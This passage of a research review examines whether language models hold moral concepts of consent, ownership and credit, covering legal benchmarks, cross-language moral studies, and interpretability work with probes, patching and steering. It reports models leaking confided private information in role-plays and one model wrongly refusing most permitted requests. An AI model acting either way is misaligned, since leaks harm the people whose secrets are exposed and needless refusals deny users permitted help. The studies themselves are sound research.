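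The rules on permitted copying also differ. Under fair use, a US court can excuse a kind of copying that no legislator foresaw, whereas an EU court can excuse copying only if it falls under one of a closed list of exceptions. Scharrenberg and Sun describe a case in which a Munich court held that a model that has memorized song lyrics contains a reproduction of them, and that the EU's exception for text and data mining did not cover that reproduction.

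Fair use makes it harder to separate law from morality because it lets judges draw on their own sense of what is fair. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a study of AI judges, similarly points out that when a legal standard is flexible, a judge who seems to depart from the law may be using the discretion the standard allows. The French right to be named is a better test case because it is a fairly definite rule.

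The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data unless one of several listed conditions applies. One is explicit consent, which must be free, specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. The US health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, bind health care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them. These organizations can share records for treatment and payment without the patient's authorization, but need it for most unrelated purposes.

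If Tomas's supervisor emails a client about Tomas's medical treatment, she breaks a confidence whether they work in the US or the EU, but the law differs. In the US, HIPAA does not apply to her as his employer, though other laws may. In the EU, the GDPR applies, and she would need a legal ground for the disclosure.

### What models know about the law

Some benchmarks test whether models know intellectual property rules. *MoZIP* (2024) introduced one with a quiz on the law, a set of practical questions and a task on telling patents apart. It covers ten languages, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025).

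*IPBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on a larger set of 10,374 questions in English and Chinese about US and Chinese law. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, answered 75.8% correctly overall. It scored 97% on recalling legal concepts and 84% on identifying who holds the rights, but only 64% on deciding whether an act infringes them. These models are now old. More importantly, every question has a legally correct answer and none asks whether the act is wrong, so even a perfect score would be no evidence about a model's moral concepts.

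Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PrivaCI-Bench*, did the same for privacy law. They collected 6,351 cases, mostly under HIPAA, the GDPR and the EU's AI Act, and had models classify each as permitted, prohibited or outside the law's scope. The best scores were 89% on HIPAA, 92% on the GDPR and 78% on the AI Act.

The GDPR score is less impressive than it looks. The set contains 2,462 prohibited cases and 675 permitted ones, so a model that always answered "prohibited" would score 78%. Also, the prohibited cases come from real rulings while the permitted ones draw on companies' privacy policies, so a model could do well by recognizing the kind of document.

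The HIPAA cases have the opposite imbalance. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) ran six newer models on 214 of them in *Privacy Conductor*, and only 20 were prohibited disclosures. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, matched the court-based label 87.8% of the time, but it labeled 11 of those 20 disclosures as permitted.

Each law in *PrivaCI-Bench* has its own cases, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would judge the same disclosure differently under a different law. About half of the HIPAA cases, like the supervisor's email, fall outside the law's scope. These would be good cases for asking whether a disclosure is wrong even though HIPAA doesn't forbid it, but the benchmark doesn't include that question.

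### The same facts in another country

*Place Matters* (2025) comes close to changing only the country in a prompt, using a template that names Los Angeles, London or Sydney. However, it measures how often models invent laws, not whether their verdicts change.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossLex*, compared verdicts on the same facts under Chinese, Californian and German law. In one example about permission, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent. The researchers tested models in three ways: by naming one jurisdiction, by asking them to choose between sets of three conclusions, one per jurisdiction, and by asking them to match a list of conclusions to the jurisdictions.

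| Model | One country named | Choose the full set | Match all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |

Current models can change a legal verdict when the country changes. But their scores are near-perfect partly because Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three other recent models agreed on the answer.

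They interpret the low matching scores as a failure to connect conclusions with the right legal system, but GPT-5.6 may also have had trouble with the answer format. It matched China correctly 48% of the time, California 47% and Germany 51%, and it got all three right 44% of the time. This means it mostly got all three right or all three wrong, whereas a model that confused two of the legal systems would often still get the third one right.

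*CrossLex* covers contract, consumer, criminal, family and labor law, but not copyright or privacy, and it has no moral question. Running it again with "Was this wrong?" in place of the legal question would show whether the moral verdict follows the legal one.

Users often don't say which country they mean. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short topics, such as legal protections against discrimination, in English and Chinese without naming a country. When the instructions demanded a single answer, 74.5% of the English responses assumed US rules and 53.3% of the Chinese ones assumed China's. The pattern held for all seven models, whether American or Chinese companies had developed them. (A more careful model would say that the answer depends on the country, which *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities*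 (2025) scores as the best response to such questions.)

Translating a question about copying may therefore change which country's law a model applies. This is a problem for any study that varies the language without naming the country. It is also a reason to be cautious about the ownership study, whose prompts were all in Chinese.

### The same dilemma in another language

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models on moral dilemmas in six languages. The most useful of its four datasets has judgments from native speakers of each language. The models' agreement with those judgments, measured by weighted F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

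If models had learned each community's norms along with its language, they should have agreed with Hindi speakers in Hindi about as well as with English speakers in English. The Hindi score is so low that it probably reflects a more basic problem than a difference in values. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.33 on a question with two equally common answers.

For another of their datasets, the researchers translated Chinese dilemmas, judged by Chinese annotators, into the other languages. The models' judgments matched the annotators' slightly better in Russian than in Chinese. The models' reasoning varied less across languages than their verdicts did. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning focused mostly on outcomes in five of the languages and gave more weight to duties only in Hindi.

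In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) examined whether languages carry traces of the institutions their speakers live under. He preregistered two studies with six models and nine languages, including Danish and Bengali. The models read stories and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable an act was. For each story, he averaged the ratings in each language and took the standard deviation of the nine averages, so a higher figure means more disagreement between languages.

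In the first study, the stories about institutions openly described what was wrong with the institutions. Disagreement between languages was no greater for these stories (0.188) than for personal dilemmas (0.200). Language explained less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings.

The second study added versions that left the institution's reliability uncertain. In one story, a police officer offers to drop a false traffic charge for a small payment, and the driver pays. In the explicit version, contesting such charges rarely succeeds, while in the ambiguous one, outcomes vary.

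| Comparison of disagreement between languages | Effect size (Cohen's *d*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous against explicit (main test) | 0.37 | 0.086 |
| Ambiguous against personal dilemmas | 1.11 | 0.007 |
| Explicit against personal dilemmas | 0.60 | 0.142 |

The main test did not reach statistical significance. The large effect in the second row comes from a secondary comparison, and the personal dilemmas had lower ratings overall, which may have left less room for languages to differ. Disagreement between pairs of languages also did not correlate significantly with the difference between their countries' institutions (*r* = 0.16, *p* = 0.21). The correlation was significant when Powdthavee left out Chinese (*r* = 0.52, *p* = 0.03), but he chose to do so after seeing the data and treats the result as a hypothesis to test.

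The bribery stories showed some of the widest disagreement. The ambiguous traffic stop scored highest in its group (0.341), followed by payments for a shop permit (0.254) and to a customs official (0.224). Models judged these acts less acceptable in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. None of the 39 stories concerns copying or credit. The closest are personal dilemmas about keeping a friend's confidence and a sibling who secretly takes a double share of an inheritance.

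Powdthavee suggests that training for consistent values suppresses the differences between languages when a story openly mentions a failing institution. A simpler possible explanation is that the model applies the same moral principle in both languages but assumes different facts. When it reads the ambiguous story in Danish, it may assume that Danish courts would hear the driver fairly, and when it reads the story in Bengali, it may assume that a complaint would achieve nothing. In the explicit version, the model doesn't have to guess whether the institution works.

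### Separating law, culture and competence

A model's verdict could change between languages because it applies a different law, because its training text reflects different cultural norms, or because it has a weaker command of one language. Naming the country in the prompt specifies which law applies, but the answer may then also reflect that country's customs. Using an invented country avoids this problem if the prompt states the relevant law.

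| If the verdict depends on | Changing the stated law, same language | Changing the language, same stated law |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Verdict follows the law | No change |
| Cultural norms | No change | Verdict moves toward that of native speakers |
| Competence in the language | No change | Verdict becomes more erratic, with more mistakes about the facts |

For the century-old novel, this takes four prompts: English and Hindi versions of a country that protects the author's name forever, and of one that doesn't. If *v* is the share of runs in which the model calls the act wrong, the effect of the law in English is

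*v(English, protected) − v(English, unprotected)*

and the effect of language under the first law is

*v(Hindi, protected) − v(English, protected)*

Researchers need to run each prompt many times. When Thornton and colleagues had models label the same 105 documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 resulting access decisions varied, depending on the model.

To distinguish cultural differences from weak Hindi, a study also needs Hindi speakers' own verdicts and a few factual questions, such as who wrote the novel. If the model gets the facts right in Hindi and its verdict moves toward the Hindi speakers' verdicts, cultural norms are the more likely explanation. It would also help to ask the model, in both English and Hindi, how Hindi speakers would judge the case. If it predicts their verdict well in English but not in Hindi, it has learned the norm but has trouble with the language.

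## Whether models have separate internal machinery for moral judgment

Even if a model condemns, in every language and under every law, the man who put his name on the century-old novel, its verdict doesn't show whether it uses components that deal only with moral questions or the same ones it uses to judge bad table manners. The strongest case for separate moral machinery would combine three findings: the model's hidden states carry moral content, they distinguish one kind of moral content from another, and the components that produce the verdict matter more for moral judgments than for other judgments. Researchers looked for all three in 2026, though ownership, consent and credit were not their main focus.

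### Reading moral content from the hidden states

Much of this work borrows its categories from Moral Foundations Theory, according to which people's moral judgments rest on a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the first five in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, and about 200 more in which someone merely breaks a social convention. For each foundation, they averaged the model's hidden states *h* over its scenarios and subtracted the average for the conventions:

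*v = mean(h, foundation) − mean(h, convention)*

The direction *v* should reflect what is moral about a scenario, not just that someone broke a rule. To test it on ordinary writing, the researchers gave the models Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral foundation and measured how far each post's hidden state pointed along *v*.

In all seven base models, posts about a foundation scored slightly higher on its direction than comparison posts. In the typical base model, a random post about authority outscored a random comparison post 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For loyalty, the figure was 56%. These figures come from the layer where each direction worked best, so they overstate how well the directions worked across layers. In about a third of the layers in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the comparison posts tended to score higher.

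Tidier text gives much clearer results. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson trained linear probes to tell sentences about each of the six foundations from neutral sentences of similar length and structure. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open-weight model, every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer. But each probe had only 16 test sentences, so its true accuracy could be as low as about 79%. The probes also scored at least 94% at the first layer, where the model has done little to combine words into meanings, so vocabulary probably explains much of their success.

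Yu and colleagues also steered the models by adding the direction for a moral foundation to their internal states. This raised a model's score for that foundation on a standard moral questionnaire, and the change was nearly proportional to the amount added in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. But steering also shifted the models' answers about their political views, which suggests that the directions represent more than moral content.

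Both studies found these directions in base models, which had not yet been trained to follow a developer's rules. In OLMo-2 1B, the pattern formed within the first 5,000 training steps. These models therefore learned at least some of their moral distinctions by predicting text alone.

### One moral detector or several

A model could pass all these tests with a single detector for "this is a moral matter". To check for that, Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions of the six probes by their cosine similarity:

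*cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)*

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the two point almost the same way. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. A hidden state in OLMo-2 1B has 2,048 dimensions, and in a space that large, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0.

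The probes for the six moral foundations had an average pairwise cosine of 0.26, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Every pair was positive. Each foundation therefore has its own direction, but all six share a common component. Six probes for non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment, had an average cosine of only 0.013.

The twentyfold difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because tense and topic have no obvious reason to share anything, while the six foundations all belong to one domain. Six kinds of emotion would be a harder comparison. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that a control for emotion is missing, and that what the moral probes share may reflect how emotionally charged moral sentences are. The difference also depends on the choice of neutral sentences. When the non-moral probes used one shared set of neutral statements instead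 of matched ones, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral probes.

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Neither study found this division. Reblitz-Richardson's significance test could not have confirmed it, because six foundations can split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible *p*-value was 0.10. Yu and colleagues found that fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of their 14 models, and that loyalty and authority almost merged in all 14. They still interpret their results as supporting theories that morality has several irreducible parts over theories that reduce it to harm. If they are right, the parts that models distinguish are not quite those that Moral Foundations Theory proposes.

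None of the six foundations is ownership, consent or credit. Plagiarism might count as cheating and so fall under fairness, but a fairness probe that responded to plagiarism wouldn't show that the model distinguishes plagiarism from other cheating, such as rigging an exam. Oliver Curry's theory of morality as cooperation, which Reblitz-Richardson mentions as an alternative, would suit the subject better. One of its seven moral domains is respect for property, particularly for whoever had a thing first, which is also one of the grounds on which preschoolers judge ownership. But the theory has no separate domain for consent or credit.

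Reblitz-Richardson's work on dilemmas suggests a way to test whether a model builds concepts like consent from the moral foundations. In one dilemma, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. A probe for such dilemmas gives a unit vector *d*. The share of *d* that the two foundations account for is the squared length of *d*'s projection onto the plane spanned by their directions. This share averaged 12%, compared with 4% for planes spanned by foundations that the dilemma didn't involve. A researcher could train a probe on uses of a work with and without permission and calculate the same share. A high share would suggest that the model represents consent as a mixture of foundations, such as fairness and liberty. A low share would be ambiguous, because the probe might have found a separate concept of consent or something that isn't moral at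 all.

### Moral verdicts and other verdicts

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (November 2026), Davide Liga, Liuwen Yu and Matteo Magnini tested whether the components that change a model's verdict are specific to moral judgment. They compared moral judgments with judgments based on other norms, with and without the word "morally" in the prompt.

For the comparison, the researchers wrote minimal pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens (words or pieces of words). Five people who didn't know the study's purpose rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 for which at least four raters agreed with them about which version was better and whether the standard involved was moral, non-moral or absent.

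| Standard | Pairs | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host of a party |
| Taste | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
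| None | 40 | The harvest after steady rain / severe drought |

On a scale from 0 to 3, the raters gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about the other four norms, which served as controls, an average of 0.2. The raters therefore hardly saw the controls as moral questions, though these also involved judging conduct.

Liga and colleagues tested the phrases on 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt began with two example sentences, to elicit a good-or-bad answer, and ended with the phrase followed by either "is morally" or just "is". A phrase's score was the total probability of 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. The difference in score between the two versions of a phrase measures how strongly the model prefers the better one.

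They then applied activation patching to attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. Using a separate set of moral pairs, they had already located ten heads in each model that strongly affected moral answers. For each new pair, they copied the output of one head at a time from the better version into the worse one and recorded the change *e* in the score. The share of the effect that the ten heads carry is

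*share = Σ|e| over the ten heads / Σ|e| over all heads*

and the test is whether this share is larger for moral pairs:

*ratio = average share on moral pairs / average share on pairs about other norms*

Suppose the effects of all heads add up to 2.0 on a moral pair, and the ten heads account for 0.4 of that. Suppose also that the total is 1.0 on an etiquette pair, and the ten heads account for 0.2. Their share is 20% for both pairs, so the ratio of the shares is 1, even though their raw effect is twice as large on the moral pair.

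Raw effects were a misleading measure of moral specialization. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 attention heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on neutral descriptions, but the average effect was almost the same for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms in the same wording.

The ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Liga and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful difference. The heads that contribute to a model's negative judgments of moral wrongs, such as cruelty to a child, therefore contribute about as much to its negative judgments of non-moral failings, such as bad gardening.

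The models also depend on these heads. When the researchers replaced the heads' output with its average, the typical model lost 23% of its preference on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms, with "morally" in the prompt. Repeating the removal on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of everyday moral judgments, eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. The removal mostly weakened the verdicts without reversing them. With "morally" in the prompt, an acceptable scenario outscored an unacceptable one about 90% of the time before the removal and 86% after it.

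These heads may not be specific to norms. Liga and colleagues added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, but nobody's conduct is at issue. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms, so "evaluation circuit" is a better name for them than "moral circuit".

A steering experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers computed a direction from the better and worse versions of the non-moral norm pairs. Adding it made every kind of verdict, including moral verdicts, more favorable in all 14 models. Anyone who claims to have found a direction for consent will have to show that it isn't just this general one.

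The general approval direction is compatible with the separate moral foundations identified using probes, because a model can represent many moral subjects and still evaluate them all in the same way. The foundation probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones, so they detect what a text is about, whereas the approval direction separates good conduct from bad. Approval directions computed from moral pairs and from other norm pairs had cosines between 0.72 and 0.94, far above the 0.26 between foundations.

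The evidence is weaker for choices than for verdicts. When the models had to choose between two versions labeled A and B, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any random set in only six of the 14 models on moral pairs, and in seven on other norm pairs. An agent deciding whether to copy a paragraph is making a choice, so it may rely on these heads less than a model that calls the copying "wrong".

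### Features that follow the word "morally"

Many researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts in a model. This second network approximates the model's hidden state as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature has a recognizable meaning. But a feature that is active only on moral prompts may be responding to their wording rather than their subject.

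Liga and colleagues found this problem in Llama 3.2 1B. They swapped the endings of moral and neutral prompts and measured the average activation of 91 features that had separated the two.

| Content of the phrase | Ends in "morally" | Ends in a neutral word such as "typically" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

In tests with the new pairs, the features responded mostly to the last word in all 14 autoencoders. When both kinds of phrase ended in "morally", non-moral descriptions like the one of the harvest activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. The features barely activated when the cue came at the front, as in "Morally speaking".

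Yu and colleagues were less exposed to this problem, because they chose features by comparing moral scenarios with breaches of convention in the same format. In 17 of 20 cases, steering with ten such features changed questionnaire answers more than steering with the whole direction did. But some of the features they assigned to authority respond to text about government regulation or the founding of institutions, which are topics rather than moral judgments. A feature active on "copyright" or "stolen" would need the same scrutiny before anyone called it a concept of ownership.

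The autoencoders also missed most of what changed between the two versions of a pair, so they could easily have missed moral features. The fact that they found few purely moral features is therefore weak evidence that the models have none.

### What the models know about the standard

The models seem to distinguish morality from manners despite the shared circuit. Liga and colleagues gave them five worked examples, then a phrase followed by "is a matter of", and compared the probabilities of words for the five standards as completions. The standard that the raters had chosen was the most probable 81% to 92% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 20% for guessing.

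This knowledge slightly influences the verdict. For the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers estimated which words each layer favored and found the direction associated with the moral words. Removing that direction, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models. Other preferences weakened less or not at all.

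Further evidence comes from 23 "twins", pairs that share a scenario but differ in who bears the consequence. For example, one driver doesn't fasten a child's seatbelt, and another doesn't fasten their own. In 84% of the twins, the models were more inclined to call the case that endangered someone else a moral matter. They also judged that case more strongly in 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less strongly in none. So the models often treat wronging someone as worse than being careless with oneself.

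The small effect on the verdict may partly reflect the choice of pairs. Mocking a crying child is bad by whichever standard the model applies, so losing track of the standard changes little. The researchers also dropped pairs in which a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. Ines's situation is harder because copying Tomas's idea would be prudent for her but morally wrong. In such cases the verdict depends on which standard the model applies, so removing the moral direction might have a much larger effect.

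### Consent, property and larger models

Some of the 80 moral pairs are about consent or property, and the rest are about harm, fairness, honesty or loyalty. The main results pool all the pairs, with no separate figures for consent or property, either for the ratio or for the effect of removing the heads. A pooled ratio near 1 is possible even if the heads treat consent somewhat differently from cruelty. Liga and colleagues have released the pairs and the result files, so another researcher could sort the pairs by topic. If the six topics were equally common, each would have about 13 pairs, enough for only a rough estimate.

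The largest model in the study by Liga and colleagues had 14 billion parameters, and nobody outside the leading companies can run these tests on their much more capable models. Specialization did not clearly grow with size. The largest base model, Qwen2.5 14B, had the highest ratio with the word "morally", 1.22, but the ratio fell to 0.91 without the word and was 1.03 in the instruction-tuned version. Yu and colleagues included a 70-billion-parameter model but did not compare the components behind moral verdicts with those behind other verdicts. Liga and colleagues also gave the instruction-tuned models plain text to complete, without the usual chat format, so these models may work differently when they answer a user.

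### Shared machinery in models and in people

If the shared circuit is evidence that these models have no moral concepts, only a general sense of good and bad, then people might not have moral concepts either, because psychologists dispute whether moral judgment is separate from other judgments by norms. Brain imaging hasn't settled the matter. In the research that Yu and colleagues review, different moral concerns activate overlapping brain regions, but the patterns of activity within those regions are distinguishable. Researchers have found something similar in models, which contain information about the standard alongside a common system for reaching verdicts.

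The shared circuit is evidence against separate moral machinery, but not against moral concepts. A model could judge conduct on grounds beyond law, custom and instruction without having a component that handles only moral questions. Similarly, a person could use the same part of the brain to condemn theft and bad grammar and still know that only theft wrongs somebody.

This reply only removes an objection. Positive evidence would have to show that the grounds for a moral verdict differ from the grounds for a conventional one. Following Turiel's authority criterion, a researcher could add a sentence in which the person in charge allows the act. In a model with a moral concept of credit, a host's permission should excuse the guest who doesn't greet him, but a manager's should not excuse Ines for leaving out Tomas's name. Patching could then show whether the verdict on Ines stays the same because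 of the information about the moral standard.

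## Consent norms inside the model, and the gap between knowing and acting

Privacy is the one area where researchers have looked inside models for something close to consent. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Haoran Wang, Li Xiong and Kai Shu tested whether hidden states reflect three parameters of contextual integrity: the type of information, the recipient and the transmission principle, which covers consent. They conclude that models represent privacy norms almost perfectly but often fail to act on them. The failures are well documented, but it is much less certain that the models represent norms rather than the words that usually accompany them.

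### A probe for appropriate disclosure

The researchers wrote 500 pairs of prompts. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression either with a consulting specialist, to plan treatment, or with friends at a dinner party. Each prompt asked whether the practice was acceptable and ended with the words "From a privacy standpoint, this practice is". At that last token, where the model is about to give its verdict, the researchers recorded the hidden state *h* in every layer. They then trained a linear probe to estimate the probability that the disclosure is appropriate:

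*P(appropriate) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)*

The function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives 50% and a sum of 2 gives 88%. (The researchers first rescaled the numbers in *h* to the same mean and spread.)

The researchers tested Llama 3.1, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, in versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In all four, the probe at the best layer perfectly separated the researchers' own prompts. ConfAIde was a harder test because its scenarios come from a different source. The score on this test is the chance that the probe ranks a random appropriate disclosure above a random inappropriate one, so guessing gives 0.5. It rose from 0.56 in the early layers to 0.84 in the best layer. This suggests that the probe detects more than single words, which are already readable in early layers, although choosing the best layer inflates the top score.

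The researchers also decided which disclosures in their prompts counted as appropriate. Ganesh and colleagues criticize studies of contextual integrity for doing this. In disputed cases, a probe based on these judgments could only show whether a model represents the researchers' view.

### One direction or several

Wang, Xiong and Shu also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They applied it to the differences between the two hidden states in each pair. On ConfAIde, the first component scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, and three components together scored 0.77. Five or ten components scored slightly lower than three. They conclude that no single direction can capture privacy norms.

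The paper's own linear probe is evidence against this. It ranks every disclosure by its position along one direction, *w*, and scored 0.84, better than three principal components. One component may have scored low because of the procedure. As the paper describes it, the researchers subtracted the average difference before running the principal component analysis. If appropriate disclosures always moved the hidden state five units to the right, plus some random variation, this step would remove the five units and leave only the variation.

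They then examined the three parameters separately. For each one, they wrote 100 situations and varied only that parameter, giving it five values. In the example of Jordan, who has agreed to have a health condition shared, the five values are possible recipients, including a relative and a stranger. From the 500 resulting hidden states, the researchers computed the four-dimensional space that best separates the five values. A classifier in that space identified the parameter's values perfectly, but scored only 19% to 27% on the values of the other two parameters, where guessing gives 20%.

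The models therefore seem to represent who is asking separately from the terms on which the information was shared, but this test is easy to pass. The five recipients have different names, and a model would presumably pass the same test on five colors and five kinds of weather. The classifier also had to identify only the recipient, not whether telling that recipient was appropriate. The researchers fitted each space to all 500 examples before testing the classifier, which makes a perfect score easier to reach.

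### Leaks, and attempts to steer them away

In a test of behavior, Llama 3.1 8B played a character in 200 short scenes. In one, Alex has told Cameron about an eating disorder in confidence, and a colleague asks Cameron over lunch whether Alex is all right. GPT-4o mini judged the replies and found leaks in 42.5% of the scenes. On ConfAIde, the four models leaked in 24% to 39% of scenarios. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

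The model was allowed to share the information in half of the 200 scenes. If the judge counted leaks only in the other half, the model leaked the information in 85 of the 100 scenes where it should have kept it secret. But according to the judge's published instructions, the assistant should not reveal the information, and there is no separate version for the scenes where it may. Some of the 85 leaks could therefore come from scenes where sharing was allowed.

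The researchers then tried to reduce the leaks by steering. For each parameter, they took the direction along which its hidden states varied most, and added all three directions at once in five layers:

*h′ = h + α(v_type + v_recipient + v_principle)*

The table shows the leak rate of Llama 3.1 8B with each direction alone and with all three. The last row uses the probe's single direction instead.

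| Direction added | Role-plays (*α* = 1) | ConfAIde (*α* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 24.1% |
| Information type | 23.0% | 58.5% |
| Recipient | 18.5% | 62.6% |
| Transmission principle | 27.5% | 53.3% |
| All three | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| General privacy direction | 21.5% | 47.4% |

The paper gives the role-play result for all three directions as 5% in some places and 0.5% in others. Its reported 98.8% improvement is consistent only with 0.5%, since 1 − 0.5/42.5 = 0.988.

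On ConfAIde, each of the three directions alone more than doubled the leak rate, raising it by about 34, 39 and 29 percentage points. Together, they lowered it by 22 points, nearly eliminating leaks. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the three are functionally independent, because independent effects should roughly add up. The classifier test shows at most that the three parameters can be read separately, not that they affect behavior separately.

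Wang, Xiong and Shu suggest that the unsteered model already complies partly on all three parameters, and that a push along only one upsets the balance. A simpler explanation is that the combined push damages the model, and a model that can't write coherently is unlikely to reveal a secret. Adding three perpendicular directions of equal length moves the hidden state about 1.7 times as far as adding one. On 200 ordinary requests unrelated to privacy, the average helpfulness score fell from 4.58 out of 5 to 1.04 at *α* = 0.5. At *α* = 1, helpfulness, coherence and relevance all fell to 1, the lowest possible score.

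Yet the judge rated 90% of the steered role-play replies appropriate at the strength that ruined answers to ordinary requests. The judge had to decide whether a reply leaked, refused or was appropriate, but its instructions don't mention coherence, so it might have rated garbled replies appropriate. Adding three random directions with the same combined length would show how much of the effect comes from the size of the added vector alone.

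The directions were also unstable. The researchers repeated the procedure with new examples and added the subject and the sender as parameters. The transmission-principle direction alone then raised the leak rate on the role-plays from 42.5% to 49.5%, whereas the earlier version had lowered it to 27.5%. In Llama 2, steering along the original three directions raised the leak rate on ConfAIde from 23.7% to 43.3%. If the transmission-principle direction represented consent, its effect should not depend so much on the examples used to find it.

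Steering along a single direction can work in some settings. *SALT* (2025) reports that it consistently reduced leaks in the written reasoning of three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, while maintaining the quality of their answers.

### Telling a norm from a word

Probes for harmful requests show how easily a probe can learn vocabulary instead of a concept. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven models and got accuracy above 98% on familiar datasets. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognized only 8% to 37% of these sentences as harmless. They also flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such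 as a question about how to kill a Python process.

A comparable control for consent could use two prompts with the same words, "Jordan agreed, but the neighbor refused" and "The neighbor agreed, but Jordan refused". A classifier that only counts words can't distinguish them. If the information is about Jordan, a probe for consent should classify the disclosure as appropriate only in the first case. Another pair could keep Jordan's agreement but make the information about someone else, and the probe should then no longer classify the disclosure as appropriate.

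The closest existing test, in *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026), compares the same action with and without authorization. A probe on the model's hidden states distinguished the two cases with a score of 0.916, while a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.945. The hidden states do carry the distinction, but in this test they offered no advantage over the text.

Kim, Yang and Jung (2026), in *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention*, separated what the user has forbidden from what the task doesn't require. They point out that a hotel may have good reason to know about a guest's disability, but the guest may still prefer not to mention it. Their models received a user's personal details and a policy stating which of them the model could share. Adding the policy often changed nothing. In cases where it should have made the model withhold a detail,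 Gemma 3 4B gave the same kind of response with and without it 74% of the time, and Qwen2.5 7B did so 51% of the time. (These figures include cases in which the model refused both times, which would have been correct under the policy.)

Kim and colleagues trained probes on individual attention heads to distinguish three cases: the model may share a detail, the user has forbidden sharing it, or the task doesn't need it. They used the heads whose probes were most accurate to predict which case applied, and changed those heads' output to favor the right response. Under a policy that allowed only the user's name, Qwen2.5 7B wrongly refused 74% of permitted requests. Changing random heads reduced this to 56%, and changing the selected heads reduced it to 33%, without increasing improper disclosures.

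This is better evidence than a probe score alone, because the heads that carried the distinction also had more influence on the response. But the prompt listed each detail as accessible or denied and told the model how to respond in each case, so a probe could succeed by matching the requested detail to the list. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would respect a user who said in conversation that she would rather not mention her disability.

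### Two explanations of the gap

One explanation of the gap is that the model represents the norm but doesn't use it when writing a reply. The probe's prompts contained questions about privacy, whereas the role-plays didn't. If the norm becomes active only when somebody raises the subject, probe scores would be good and leaks would still be frequent. Consistent with this explanation, *Capable but Careless* (2026) found that added instructions alone sharply reduced newer agents' disclosures while making them more useful.

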